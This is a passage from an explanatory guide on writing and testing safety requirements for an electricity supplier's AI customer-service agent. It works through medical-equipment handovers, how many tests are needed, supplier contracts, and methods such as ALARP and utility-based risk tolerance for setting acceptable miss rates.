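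The same steps for the supplier's agent might look like this, with invented figures.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated worry | Customers with medical equipment must reach a person. |
| Hazard | The agent is handling a conversation from a home where someone depends on medical equipment, and no member of staff knows. |
| System-level safety requirement | A member of staff opens any conversation that mentions medical equipment within two minutes. |
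| Requirement on the agent | The agent hands over in the same turn, meaning in its next reply, with a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. |
| Requirements on everything else | The queue software delivers the handover within five seconds, and enough staff are on duty to open it. |
| Acceptance test | The agent handles about 3,000 test conversations that mention medical equipment without a miss. |

Writing out the whole chain helps the supplier decide where to spend money. Suppose the agent misses 1 in 1,000 medical conversations, and staff open 1 in 100 handovers too late. About 11 in 1,000 medical conversations would go wrong, ten of them because of staff delays. The supplier would gain far more from adding a second person to the night shift than from improving the agent. Hawkins and colleagues make the related point that engineers should take account of human oversight when they allocate requirements,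 including people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

The system-level requirement covers "any" conversation, but the agent may miss one in 1,000. At 100 medical conversations a month, that is about one miss every ten months. Either another safeguard has to catch the missed conversation, or a director has to accept the miss.

AMLAS needs some adapting for this job. It focuses mainly on models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use, whereas the supplier's developer probably built the agent on a general-purpose language model that another company trained. The developer can't set requirements for that company's training data. The full process also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied it to an emergency brake for cars, reports that it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. But the first two stages depend very little on how the model was trained,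 and a deployer needs them most.

### Wording the requirement on the agent

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveyed the literature and concluded that neither AMLAS nor its companion method for whole systems gives detailed guidance on how to structure these requirements, evaluate them or trace them to their origins. Hawkins is also the lead author of AMLAS. The survey found few concrete solutions elsewhere.

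*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, a later paper by Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), partly fills the gap. They worked through a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, starting with a conventional requirement: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions. This is clear enough for ordinary software, but it doesn't allow for a component that is sometimes wrong. Their template adds the missing parts, and the supplier could fill it in as follows.

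| Part of the template | The supplier's agent |
|---|---|
| Context in which the requirement applies | Web chats in English, including during power cuts |
| Condition that triggers it | The customer mentions anything on the supplier's list of medical equipment, in any wording |
| Metric | Replies that the agent sends after the first mention without handing over |
| Acceptance criterion | None |
| Number of inputs over which to judge it | One conversation |
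| Probability of failure | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% |

The number of inputs matters because a system that receives many may be able to tolerate errors on some of them. The car can tolerate an error of more than 0.66 metres in its estimated position for up to 143 consecutive video frames, because a brief error does not take it out of its lane. A family in a power cut may send only one message before the phone dies, so there may be no later reply to correct a wrong answer.

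The case study also shows how a chain of requirements can weaken. The top requirement is a failure probability below one in 100 million per hour. Allowing for errors that persist from one frame to the next, Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated that the model needed an accuracy of at least 97.3%. They then set the requirement at 88.9%, citing safeguards elsewhere in the car and the results of validation. Relying on other safeguards is reasonable if each has its own requirement. Adjusting a threshold in light of test results is more dangerous, because the team may end up setting it at whatever level its current model already reaches.

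Before anyone tests the agent, the supplier should check that the requirement itself would prevent the harm. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts in the field review it, or that engineers simulate a system that obeys it and watch what happens. Either check would probably find a serious gap here, because even an agent that always obeyed the requirement would not hand over the daughter who asks only when the power will be back.

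One solution is a fixed rule outside the model. If the account lists medical equipment and the customer asks about a power cut, the software hands the conversation to a person, regardless of what the agent does. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, expects many AI systems to need a rule-based layer of this kind. Engineers can check such a rule by reading and testing ordinary code. The payment software should likewise enforce the £200 limit on refunds, rather than leaving it to the agent's judgement.

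### What makes a requirement poor

These invented drafts each have a common fault.

| Draft | Fault | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must respond appropriately to vulnerable customers. | Vague terms | The agent must hand over if the customer mentions anything on the equipment list, which includes ventilators, insulin fridges and electric wheelchairs. |
| The agent must tell the customer that a member of staff will reply shortly. | No stated conditions | The agent must say this only if the queue software has confirmed the handover. Otherwise it must show the emergency number. |
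| The agent must be highly accurate. | No measure | The agent must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 medical conversations and hand over no more than 5% of the others. |
| The agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. | Conflict with the handover in the same turn | The agent must hand over medical conversations first, and staff must confirm the customer's identity. |

Missing conditions are hard to notice because a requirement often looks complete without them. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) gives the example "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light". This seems unambiguous, but it doesn't cover a police officer waving the car through or a broken signal. Human drivers make these exceptions without being told, so people who write requirements tend to forget them.

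Some terms, such as Shahbeigi and Hawkins's example of "pedestrian", cannot be defined completely enough to settle every case. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. "Medical equipment" may be just as hard to define. If two call-centre workers disagree about whether a heated blanket for a circulation disorder counts, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has no definite meaning for blankets. The supplier should have several people label the test conversations independently and settle their disagreements before the developer runs the test.

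#### Choosing the measure

Customers have long had difficulty with performance measures in machine learning. For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists, one of whom said that customers did not understand the measures. Another warned that if 10% of the records in a dataset contain errors, a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate. Its recall, the share of real errors it finds, would be zero. Four interviews can't establish how common such misunderstandings were, but accuracy can mislead in the same way whenever the event to be detected is rare.

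The supplier could make a similar mistake with its limit of 1 in 1,000. If the contract counts misses as a share of all 20,000 conversations, the agent is allowed to miss 20 a month, which is a fifth of the conversations that mention medical equipment. The requirement has to set the limit as a share of those conversations only.

Recall is not enough by itself, because an agent that hands over every conversation would have perfect recall. Vogelsang and Borg advise asking whether false alarms and misses are equally bad. For the supplier, misses are clearly worse, but false alarms still do harm if they delay the response to a real emergency. With the 5% limit in the table, staff would receive up to 995 false alarms a month along with the 100 medical conversations, so only about 9% of handovers would be medical. One of the data scientists preferred a measure called lift, which compares a result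 with random choice. Since medical conversations make up 0.5% of the total, the lift would be about 18. The head of customer service might find that figure easier to accept than 9%, but the night-shift supervisor would still have to open all 1,095 conversations.

Researchers disagree about whether to combine such measures. Vogelsang and Borg cite the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng's advice to give a project a single number to improve, because it makes progress easier to see. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their tests but behave in unintended ways. Ng's advice makes sense for a team choosing between prototypes. For acceptance, the supplier should keep the two limits separate, because in a combined score fewer false alarms could offset a missed ventilator.

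#### A police force's requirements

The Netherlands Police went through part of this process with a prototype that uses generative AI to write police reports from transcripts of audio recordings. *Requirements Elicitation for Prototype-driven AI Engineering*, by Van Vliet, Westerkamp and colleagues, describes nine interviews, each including a demonstration of the prototype, with people including an interrogator, a legal adviser, a data scientist and an AI safety expert. The first of three phases produced 23 requirements, and the researchers took 18 of them to other specialists, who looked for obstacles and then for solutions.

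One requirement was that the output should be accurate, meaning correct in context and in line with users' expectations. In the second phase, participants pointed out that parts of this were subjective and depended on knowledge of police work. In the third, they proposed benchmark tests to keep checking that the reports were factually correct. This is progress but not yet an acceptance test, because someone still has to decide which recordings to use and what counts as an error. They also have to decide how many errors of each kind are too many, since leaving out a suspect's denial is much worse than misspelling a street name.

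The project's most useful findings were two barriers that no accuracy test would have revealed. Nobody knew whether the reports would be legally valid at later stages of a case, and the prototype sent data to third parties, which the police did not allow. The second barrier is easy to turn into a requirement that an engineer can verify by inspecting where the data goes. Van Vliet and colleagues ran only one round with one prototype, and they acknowledge that the participants' extensive knowledge may explain much of the success.

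### How many tests are enough

The figure of about 3,000 tests comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the agent's true miss rate. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The supplier wants an agent with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 to have no more than a 5% chance of passing by luck:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of tests:

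*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the agent must pass 2,995 tests without a miss. The number of tests is approximately 3/*p*, so a limit of 1 in 100 requires about 300 tests, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

The 95% confidence means that the procedure would reject a barely unacceptable agent 95% of the time. An agent that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good agents of this type usually are.

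The test is strict in a way that developers may not expect.

| True miss rate | Chance of passing 2,995 tests without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

An agent that misses half as often as the requirement allows would still fail nearly four times out of five. The supplier could instead allow one miss in about 4,740 tests, which gives the same confidence and makes a good agent more likely to pass. But both sides have to choose the rule in advance. If they add tests only after seeing a miss, a bad agent gets a second chance to pass and the 5% limit no longer holds.

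Collecting 3,000 real conversations for the tests would take two and a half years at 100 a month, and customers would bear the risk in the meantime. The supplier therefore has to start with old chats and calls, and write the remaining test conversations.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Written tests can easily break both assumptions.

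Suppose the supplier has a language model reword each of 30 old conversations 100 times, producing 3,000 tests. If the agent treats all versions of a conversation alike, these are equivalent to only 30 independent tests, and passing them all shows only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%. The effective number of tests will usually be between 30 and 3,000, because rewording does change some answers.

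Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that repeated failures are a problem for any calculation of this kind, because a blind spot can make a model fail every time it meets a certain input. If the agent doesn't recognise "breathing machine", a family that uses those words faces a miss rate of 100%, whatever the average is. The researchers hold that teams must eliminate such failures during development, and that a team that can reproduce a failure in validation must reject its earlier assumptions and go back through the safety process. The supplier should therefore investigate every miss, even if the rule permits one.

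Tests that don't resemble real use can be worse, because the results don't show the problem. If 2% of real medical conversations contain wording that appears nowhere in the tests, and the agent misses half of these, its overall miss rate would be at least 1%, ten times the limit, even if it missed none in testing.

Hawkins and colleagues require training and test data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and these properties can help here. They cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. The supplier could list the ways its conversations vary, such as typing errors, slang, very short messages and poor English, then make sure the tests include each one. It should also report results separately for each group, because if only 50 of 3,000 test messages come from people with poor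 English, the overall result is little evidence of how well the system works for them.

A third problem arises if the developer sees the tests. Under AMLAS, verification uses separate data that the developer doesn't use to build the model. Without that separation, the developer could fix only the phrases that failed and leave similar ones broken. Testing many versions causes a similar problem, even with new tests each time. An agent with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing once, but if ten such versions are tested, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

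The 3,000 tests are still useful despite these weaknesses. A failure is informative, and few agents with a large blind spot in ordinary wording would pass. But if the supplier writes "fewer than 1 in 1,000" in its records, it should also describe how it obtained the tests. It will need to keep counting misses after launch and test again when the model changes.

### Passing the requirements on

The supplier bought its agent, so it depends on another company to meet most of these requirements. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from the British technology trade association techUK, notes that most organisations running essential services buy AI instead of building it, which makes the purchase a good time to check it. Sharing evidence between buyers could also reduce costs. A developer could give many customers the same security evidence, but the electricity supplier would learn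 almost nothing about ventilators from a test with a bank's conversations.

Requirements can reach the developer in several forms. These are invented examples.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Contract term | The developer repeats the acceptance test before it replaces the model, and reports any missed handover within 24 hours of learning about it. |
| Instructions for use | The developer has tested the agent only for web chats in English, so the supplier must not connect it to the telephone line. |
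| Evidence request | The developer provides the result of every test conversation, with the version of the model and the settings. |

Instructions for use also create work for the deployer. If they require the supplier to keep the equipment list up to date, someone at the company must be assigned to do it. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires instructions that cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and known circumstances that could create risks, and deployers must follow them. The supplier's agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the supplier would have to ask for the same information in its contract.

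Contracts often neglect what happens after an accident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents saw a need for stronger contract terms on notification and vendors' responsibilities. MeriTalk reports that they also stressed incident responders' need for access to useful evidence. If the agent missed a ventilator, the supplier would want the chat log, the model version and a record of what the agent tried to do. The developer may hold all three and, without a contract term, could refuse to share them.

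Responsibility can also be lost when several companies supply parts of one system. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a SANS Institute survey about AI and the control systems of industrial plants. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the control system, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%. These setups typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents what the combination can do. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag unusual values and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. A deployer can write each check as a requirement and test it without knowing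 anything about the model's training.

#### What to ask of a general-purpose model's developer

The company that trained the underlying language model may not know of the electricity supplier, and is unlikely to negotiate a miss rate for ventilators with a customer of its customer. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to give documentation on capabilities and limitations to companies that build systems on them. This duty covers the agent's developer, but a deployer that only uses the finished product has to get the information through its own contract.

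It can reasonably ask for the model's name and version, its known limitations, the uses its terms forbid, where customers' data goes and how much notice the model developer gives before withdrawing a version. But it can't reasonably expect a promise that the model will recognise every description of a ventilator. That has to be a requirement on the agent as a whole, which the agent's developer can meet with a different model, a word list or a fixed rule.

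#### Help for operators of critical infrastructure

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure such as energy and water. The profile will guide operators towards suitable risk management practices, then help them communicate their requirements "in an actionable way" to developers and others in the supply chain. It will cover the sector's need for explanations, rigorous testing, and systems that behave predictably, degrade gracefully and fail safely.

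The April note is two pages long and contains no template or worked requirement, so an operator can't use it yet. Its terms also need to be made specific, as the supplier's first sentence did. A developer can't act on "fail safely" until the operator has described the safe state. A valve's safe state might be closed. If the queue software is down, the safe state for the supplier's agent might be a message that gives the emergency number and doesn't promise a reply. Sheh and Stanley ask operators to report sources of confusion and ambiguity, and examples like this would be worth sending.

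Some operators may first have to find out what AI they have, because they can't send requirements to the developer of a system they don't know about. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, describes limited visibility of where these organisations use AI and how far they depend on it.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is putting safeguards in place. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They urge action now because changes will become difficult and extremely expensive once operators have built AI into their systems. They also expect AI to replace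 workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in.

This applies to the supplier's handover on a small scale. Before it signs the contract, the supplier can ask for a log of missed handovers or choose another developer, and it still has experienced night staff. Two years later, it may have closed the night shift because the agent seemed to be working well. The contract would still require the agent to hand over in the same turn, and the agent might still pass all 3,000 tests, but nobody would be there to open the conversation.

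## Finding out how much risk an organisation will accept

The developer can test the electricity supplier's agent against a limit of 1 missed medical conversation in 1,000, but nobody has yet given a reason for that limit. A director who chose it because it sounded strict might have chosen 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000 on another day. The choice affects how many tests the agent needs, how much it costs, and how many families don't get the help they are waiting for.

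An organisation can estimate its risk tolerance by asking people for a number, comparing the system with whatever it replaces, working out which further safeguards are worth their cost, ranking scenarios, or offering people gambles. These methods often give different answers, so using more than one is worthwhile.

### Asking for an error rate

The quickest method is to ask outright. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Obligation to Specification*, a study of the EU's AI Act and requirements engineering (defining what a system must do). They interviewed ten experts and used the findings to design an online survey, which 15 people completed in early 2026. Eleven of the 15 worked on projects that the Act affects, and five worked in high-risk areas. The questions included what error rate and how much autonomy they would accept from AI agents that help with requirements, for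 example by drafting them.

In most cases, respondents wanted an error rate of no more than 10%. Eight of the 15 would accept decisions without human approval only in low-risk uses. Eight preferred an agent that works alongside a person and always needs that person's approval, and three preferred one that only makes suggestions. People in high-risk areas were less willing to accept autonomous decisions, while those in other areas tolerated slightly more errors.

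Even with a random sample of 15, the true figure behind the "53%" could be anywhere between about 27% and 79%, and Lai and colleagues' sample was not random, because they recruited through their own networks and social media. The answers are also about office tools, where an engineer can correct a badly drafted requirement the next morning. If the supplier's agent missed 10% of medical conversations, ten families a month would be waiting for a reply that nobody was writing. The supplier should therefore reuse the questions but not adopt the 10% figure. Asking about autonomy together with errors is particularly useful, because a director might tolerate more mistakes on refunds under £50 if a member of staff approves the larger ones.

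The main weakness of asking outright is that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In a 1968 paper, the decision analyst Carl Spetzler described interviewing 36 executives of one large company about risky investments (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). He noticed that nearly all the probabilities people had given in two earlier studies were multiples of 5%, and that many people could not tell a 2% probability from a 1% one. He showed his executives a disc, part green and part red, and asked them to imagine throwing a dart at it while it spun. Some changed their answers considerably. But for a probability of 1 in 1,000, the green part would be about a third of a degree wide, so the supplier needs another way to make the number meaningful.

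### Restating the number

One way is to convert the rate into events per year:

misses per year = miss rate × relevant conversations per month × 12

For the supplier, this is 0.001 × 100 × 12, or 1.2 misses a year. All the statements in this table describe the same agent.

| Wording | Likely first reaction |
|---|---|
| The agent hands over 99.9% of medical conversations. | Excellent |
| It misses 1 in 1,000. | Good |
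| It misses about 1.2 a year. | Who are they? |
| There is a 70% chance that it will miss at least one in the next year. | Can we prevent that? |

The reactions are invented, but the effect is well known. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose paper on framing is in the same collection, found that people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. No wording is neutral, so the interviewer should show the director several wordings and ask for an answer that seems right under all of them.

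Suppose the operations director sees the yearly figure and says the supplier could defend at most one miss in ten years. There are 12,000 medical conversations in ten years, so the limit becomes 1 in 12,000. The agent now needs many more tests, about 36,000 without a failure, because the rule requires about three failure-free tests for each conversation in the limit.

| Tolerated misses | Miss rate | Failure-free tests needed | Time to collect that many real conversations |
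|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 a year | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 a year | 1 in 1,200 | About 3,600 | 3 years |
| 1 in ten years | 1 in 12,000 | About 36,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in a hundred years | 1 in 120,000 | About 360,000 | 300 years |

It would be better for the director to keep the stricter tolerance and stop relying on the agent alone than to return to 1 in 1,000. If other safeguards catch 11 of every 12 conversations that the agent misses, an agent with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough. About 35 tests without a failure would support that catch rate, provided that they use the kind of conversations the agent really misses. A safeguard that looks for the same words as the agent would fail on the same families.

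Not every miss leads to an injury. If one miss in 50 led to a serious injury, which is only a guess, 1.2 misses a year would mean one serious injury in about 42 years. If 42 suppliers of the same size used the agent, there would be about one a year among their customers. The interviewer should give the director both figures, because the first sounds reassuring on its own.

### At least as good as now

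People who find absolute numbers difficult can often say whether they would accept something worse than what they have. The supplier could listen to recordings of 400 medical calls from before it had the agent and count how many its staff failed to recognise as medical. If they missed two, the rate would be 0.5%, or six a year at the present volume.

But two misses are too few to set a precise standard. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%, or from less than one miss a year to about 22. Both a very good agent and a poor one could count as "as good as our staff". The supplier would have to listen to several thousand calls to narrow the interval much, and may not have recorded that many.

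Transport engineers have made this kind of comparison into a formal principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Different types of risk analysis* (2018), a short guide for designers of safety-critical systems, explains that a new system must pose no more risk than an equivalent existing one. French rules for public guided transport, which includes trams and metros, contain a version called GAME ("globally at least equivalent"). STRMTG, the French government's technical service for the safety of such systems, describes it in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). Its later guide, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), covers automated road passenger transport, so the principle already applies to some driverless vehicles.

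EU rail law also allows risk to be judged by comparison. In *Is it safe enough*, Van Veen (2017) lists three ways to judge whether the risk of a change to the railway is acceptable: following codes of practice, comparing with similar systems, and estimating the risk explicitly. Van Veen adds that the method covers changes to something that already exists, on the premise that the current situation is safe.

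This premise may be false for the supplier. If its staff miss six medical calls a year because the night shift is too small, an agent that also misses six would pass the comparison, even though six families would still get no help. The word "globally" can also cause problems, because it allows an improvement in one area to make up for a decline in another. The agent might answer most customers in seconds but miss twice as many calls involving ventilators. Its failures may also affect different people, since a tired employee could miss anybody's call, but an agent with a consistent weakness might miss the same family's calls every time. The supplier should make a separate comparison for each serious hazard, and for groups such as customers with poor English.

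### The dispute over baselines

Developers of the most capable AI models increasingly use a similar comparison. In their review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that many organisations now assess "marginal risk", the difference between the risk with a system and the risk in a baseline case. Older safety-critical industries mostly judge residual risk against limits set in advance.

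The best argument for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision would change. If a director insists on no more than one miss in ten years, they will reject an agent that misses 1.2 a year and keep a call centre that misses about six a year. The strict limit would then leave more families without help than a limit that allowed the agent.

The argument against judging risk relative to a baseline is that organisations can choose the baseline, and the baseline can move. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or competitors' models. If each developer accepts a little more risk than the last, the total can grow without anybody noticing, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

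The same could happen at the supplier. Suppose each new version of the agent misses 10% more medical conversations than the one before. If the first version misses 1 in 1,000, a set of 3,000 tests would produce 3 misses on average for that version and 3.3 for the next, and nobody could distinguish that difference from luck. Each version would seem as good as the last, but after eight updates the agent would miss about 2.6 conversations a year instead of 1.2.

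Ziosi and colleagues leave open how to make marginal risk comparable between organisations and sensitive to this kind of accumulation. The problem is easier for a single deployer. The supplier can keep its recordings from before it deployed the agent, compare every new version with them, and also set an absolute limit. It should do this early, because it will have no human performance left to measure once it has closed the night shift.

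### As low as reasonably practicable

Ziosi and colleagues describe three regions of risk under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. Nobody may accept a risk in the highest region, whatever its benefits. A risk in the lowest region needs no further treatment. The organisation must reduce a risk in the middle region as far as is reasonably practicable, even though it is already below the upper limit. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

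To apply ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the supplier would list the safeguards it could still add, estimate how much each would cost and reduce the risk, and add them until the next one would cost far too much for the reduction it achieved.

| Safeguard, added in this order | Yearly cost | Misses a year afterwards | Cost per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2 | – |
| A fixed rule hands over any question about a power cut if the account lists medical equipment. | £5,000 | 0.6 | About £8,000 |
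| A supervisor checks all power-cut conversations every 15 minutes. | £20,000 | 0.1 | £40,000 |
| A second person reads every message, day and night. | £600,000 | 0.05 | £12 million |

Most people would probably add the first two safeguards and refuse the third. The exercise then produces a tolerance of 0.1 misses a year without anyone having to name it beforehand, which helps when managers have no idea what number to give. ALARP also makes it harder to stop at a comfortable target, because an agent that meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 would still need the £5,000 rule.

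But "reasonably" involves a judgement about what safety is worth. Global Railway Review describes ALARP as focusing on cost-benefit analysis, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that such analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify. If one miss in 50 leads to a serious injury, the supervisor's checks cost £2 million for each injury they prevent. Someone has to decide whether that cost is reasonable, and a supplier in financial difficulty might be tempted to decide that it isn't.

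The supplier also has no official upper limit like the nuclear one. If the injuries in the example were deaths, 1.2 misses a year would mean 0.024 deaths a year, or one every 42 years, which is 240 times the nuclear limit. The comparison is rough, since the power cut creates the danger and the agent only fails to call for help. Still, a director who is comfortable with that rate should know that British nuclear regulators would not accept it from a power station.

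### Ranking scenarios

People can rank events without estimating their probabilities. An interviewer writes possible events on cards, each with a frequency, and asks the director to sort them from worst to least bad. The cards might include "£50,000 in wrong refunds, once a year" and "one customer sees another's account, once a month". "A missed medical conversation" might appear on three cards, at once a year, once in three years and once in ten years. The director then draws a line between the cards that would justify switching off the agent and those that would not. If the line falls between the cards for a missed medical conversation once in three years and once in ten, the tolerance for such misses lies between those two frequencies.

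Including some events that the company already accepts, such as a minor crash involving an engineer's van, gives the director something familiar to compare with and can expose a double standard. The interviewer should also ask about a few pairs again later. Somebody who ranks A above B, B above C and C above A has usually judged each pair on a different aspect. In Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard gives the example of a person choosing among three cars who judges one pair on performance, the next on convenience and the last on durability.

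Ranking the cards doesn't show how much worse one is than another. The director may think the two worst cards are almost equal, or that one is a hundred times worse. The result also depends on which cards are in the pack, so the line will be vague if none of them have frequencies close to it. The director may move a card down because "we have a procedure for that", so each card should describe an event that has got past all the procedures.

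### Choosing between gambles

Decision analysts, who apply probability and economics to business choices, infer someone's risk tolerance from the gambles they would take. Spetzler interviewed executives and offered each one 40 imaginary investments, 20 of $3 million and 20 of $50 million. Each investment would end in either a stated gain or loss. He lowered the chance of success until the executive would no longer invest, and recorded the chance at which the executive was indifferent between investing and declining.

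A simpler version needs only one kind of question. The interviewer asks the supplier's finance director about a project with an equal chance of gaining some amount or losing half that amount. The director accepts when the gain is £100,000 (and the loss £50,000) and again at £200,000, but hesitates at £400,000 and refuses at £800,000. The point of hesitation gives *R*, which decision analysts call the risk tolerance. *R* is an amount of money that describes someone's attitude to financial risk in general, unlike a tolerance for one particular risk, such as £5,000 a month in wrong refunds.

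*R* comes from a formula for utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome. Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, gives the usual form, where *x* is the amount gained or lost:

*u*(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/*R*)

Under this formula, each further pound lost is worse than the last. The 50-50 gamble on *R* and *R*/2 is an approximation. The point of indifference is actually about 0.96*R*, which is close enough to *R* for an interview.

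Once the supplier knows *R*, it can convert an uncertain loss into the sure loss that would be equally bad. If the possible losses follow a normal distribution, the calculation reduces to:

equivalent sure loss = mean + variance / (2*R*)

Suppose the agent's mistakes cost the supplier an average of £60,000 a year, with a standard deviation of £200,000. With *R* at £400,000, the variance term is £200,000² / £800,000, or £50,000, so the uncertain loss is as bad as a certain loss of about £110,000. The supplier should be willing to pay up to that amount to remove the risk. It would buy insurance priced at £80,000, which someone who looked only at the average loss would turn down.

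The short formula is only an approximation when losses are not normally distributed, and Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, notes that it works best for small gambles. This matters because AI failures may well be rare and expensive. An 8.3% chance of losing £727,000 has roughly the same mean and standard deviation as the loss in the example, but the utility formula itself gives an equivalent sure loss of about £142,000. The short formula understates this by £32,000.

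For ordinary refunds, *R* makes almost no difference. If the agent makes about 100 independent wrong refunds of £50 in a month, the variance term adds 31p to the expected loss of £5,000. *R* is useful for failures that happen together, such as a software error that pays £200 to thousands of customers in one night.

#### Inconsistent answers

People's choices between gambles are not fully consistent. In one of Howard's examples, a man values an equal chance of $0 or $100 at $25, and an equal chance of $25 or $100 at $40, so he should be willing to swap $40 for a 75% chance of $100. But when asked directly, he wants an 80% chance. Together, his answers imply that he doesn't care whether his chance of winning $100 is 75% or 80%, which violates one of the axioms behind the method. Howard thought it would take a miracle for anyone to answer a long series of such questions consistently. Spetzler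 dealt with this by calculating a consistent set of answers close to each executive's own. With his final formula, everyone who saw the adjusted answers preferred them to the originals.

Spetzler also found that many executives became less cautious about smaller gains and losses after considering very large ones, so he mixed up the order of his questions. An interviewer at the supplier could get a higher *R* just by asking about the £800,000 project first.

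The director's situation may also affect the answers. *A Prescriptive Model of Averse-Prone Risk Attitudes* (Harvey, 1986) models a person who normally avoids risk but seeks it when a loss would affect how they and others judge them. For example, a head of customer service whose project is over budget might gamble on an early launch to avoid admitting a loss.

#### Whose *R*?

Smith describes a long disagreement about whose attitude to risk a company should use. Some analysts interview the manager making the decision, so one department may reject a risk that another would take. Others, including Spetzler, interview the most senior executives and apply one *R* throughout the company. Spetzler regarded *R* as a policy that top managers should set. Finance theorists argue instead that a company should act for its shareholders.

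Smith calculates that a shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of a company would want the company's *R* to equal their own *R* divided by *s*, because they bear only that fraction of its losses. Someone with a personal *R* of £20,000 and a 1% stake would want the company to have an *R* of £2 million. Smith concludes that large companies whose shareholders have spread their money widely should tolerate far more financial risk than their executives usually say.

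Rules of thumb can't settle the value of *R*, because they give very different results. Howard suggested one-sixth of the book value of a company's equity, after questioning executives at three oil and chemical companies. Two of his associates suggested a fifth of the company's market value, and other researchers suggested a quarter of the annual exploration budget for an oil company's exploration unit. Bickel applied the three rules to ExxonMobil's 2005 accounts and got $18.5 billion, $70.4 billion and $241 million respectively, with the highest about 290 times the lowest.

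Even so, a rule of thumb can reveal that somebody has answered the wrong question. By Howard's rule, an *R* of £400,000 suits a company with equity of £2.4 million. If the supplier's equity is £60 million, the rule gives an *R* of £10 million, so the finance director may have been thinking of one department's budget. With *R* at £10 million, the uncertain loss in the example is equivalent to a sure loss of £62,000, and the £80,000 insurance policy is no longer worth buying.

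#### Why gambles suit money and not injuries

When a company risks its own money, the same people receive the gain and bear the loss. In the ventilator example, the supplier would save money on staff while the family would bear the injury. The finance director's willingness to lose £200,000 therefore does not show how much danger that family would accept.

Smith's model counts only what is left for shareholders after the company has paid everyone else, so an injury counts only if the company has to pay for it. If the family never complained, the calculation would leave the injury out. A larger *R* also reduces the extra weight on uncertain losses, so a richer company would appear entitled to take more risks with its customers' lives.

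Howard objected to using his methods this way. In "On Making Life and Death Decisions", which is also in the collection, he imagines offering somebody $1,000 to swallow a pill with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them. People can reasonably decide for themselves whether to accept, and analysts can help them do so consistently. But Howard thinks only the person at risk, or an agent they have chosen, may use the method. He considers anyone who imposes a large enough risk on another person without consent guilty of assault.

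Every company imposes small risks on strangers, so requiring each stranger's consent could make it impossible to operate. Howard therefore proposed that society use experience to set a maximum risk that one person may impose on another. A court could forbid an activity that exceeded this limit unless whoever imposed the risk had insurance to cover the damages. The supplier can also start by setting a limit, without waiting for new laws. It would hear from the families concerned, limit how often the agent may miss a medical conversation, and only then use *R* for the remaining financial risks, including compensation and fines.

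### When the board and the staff disagree

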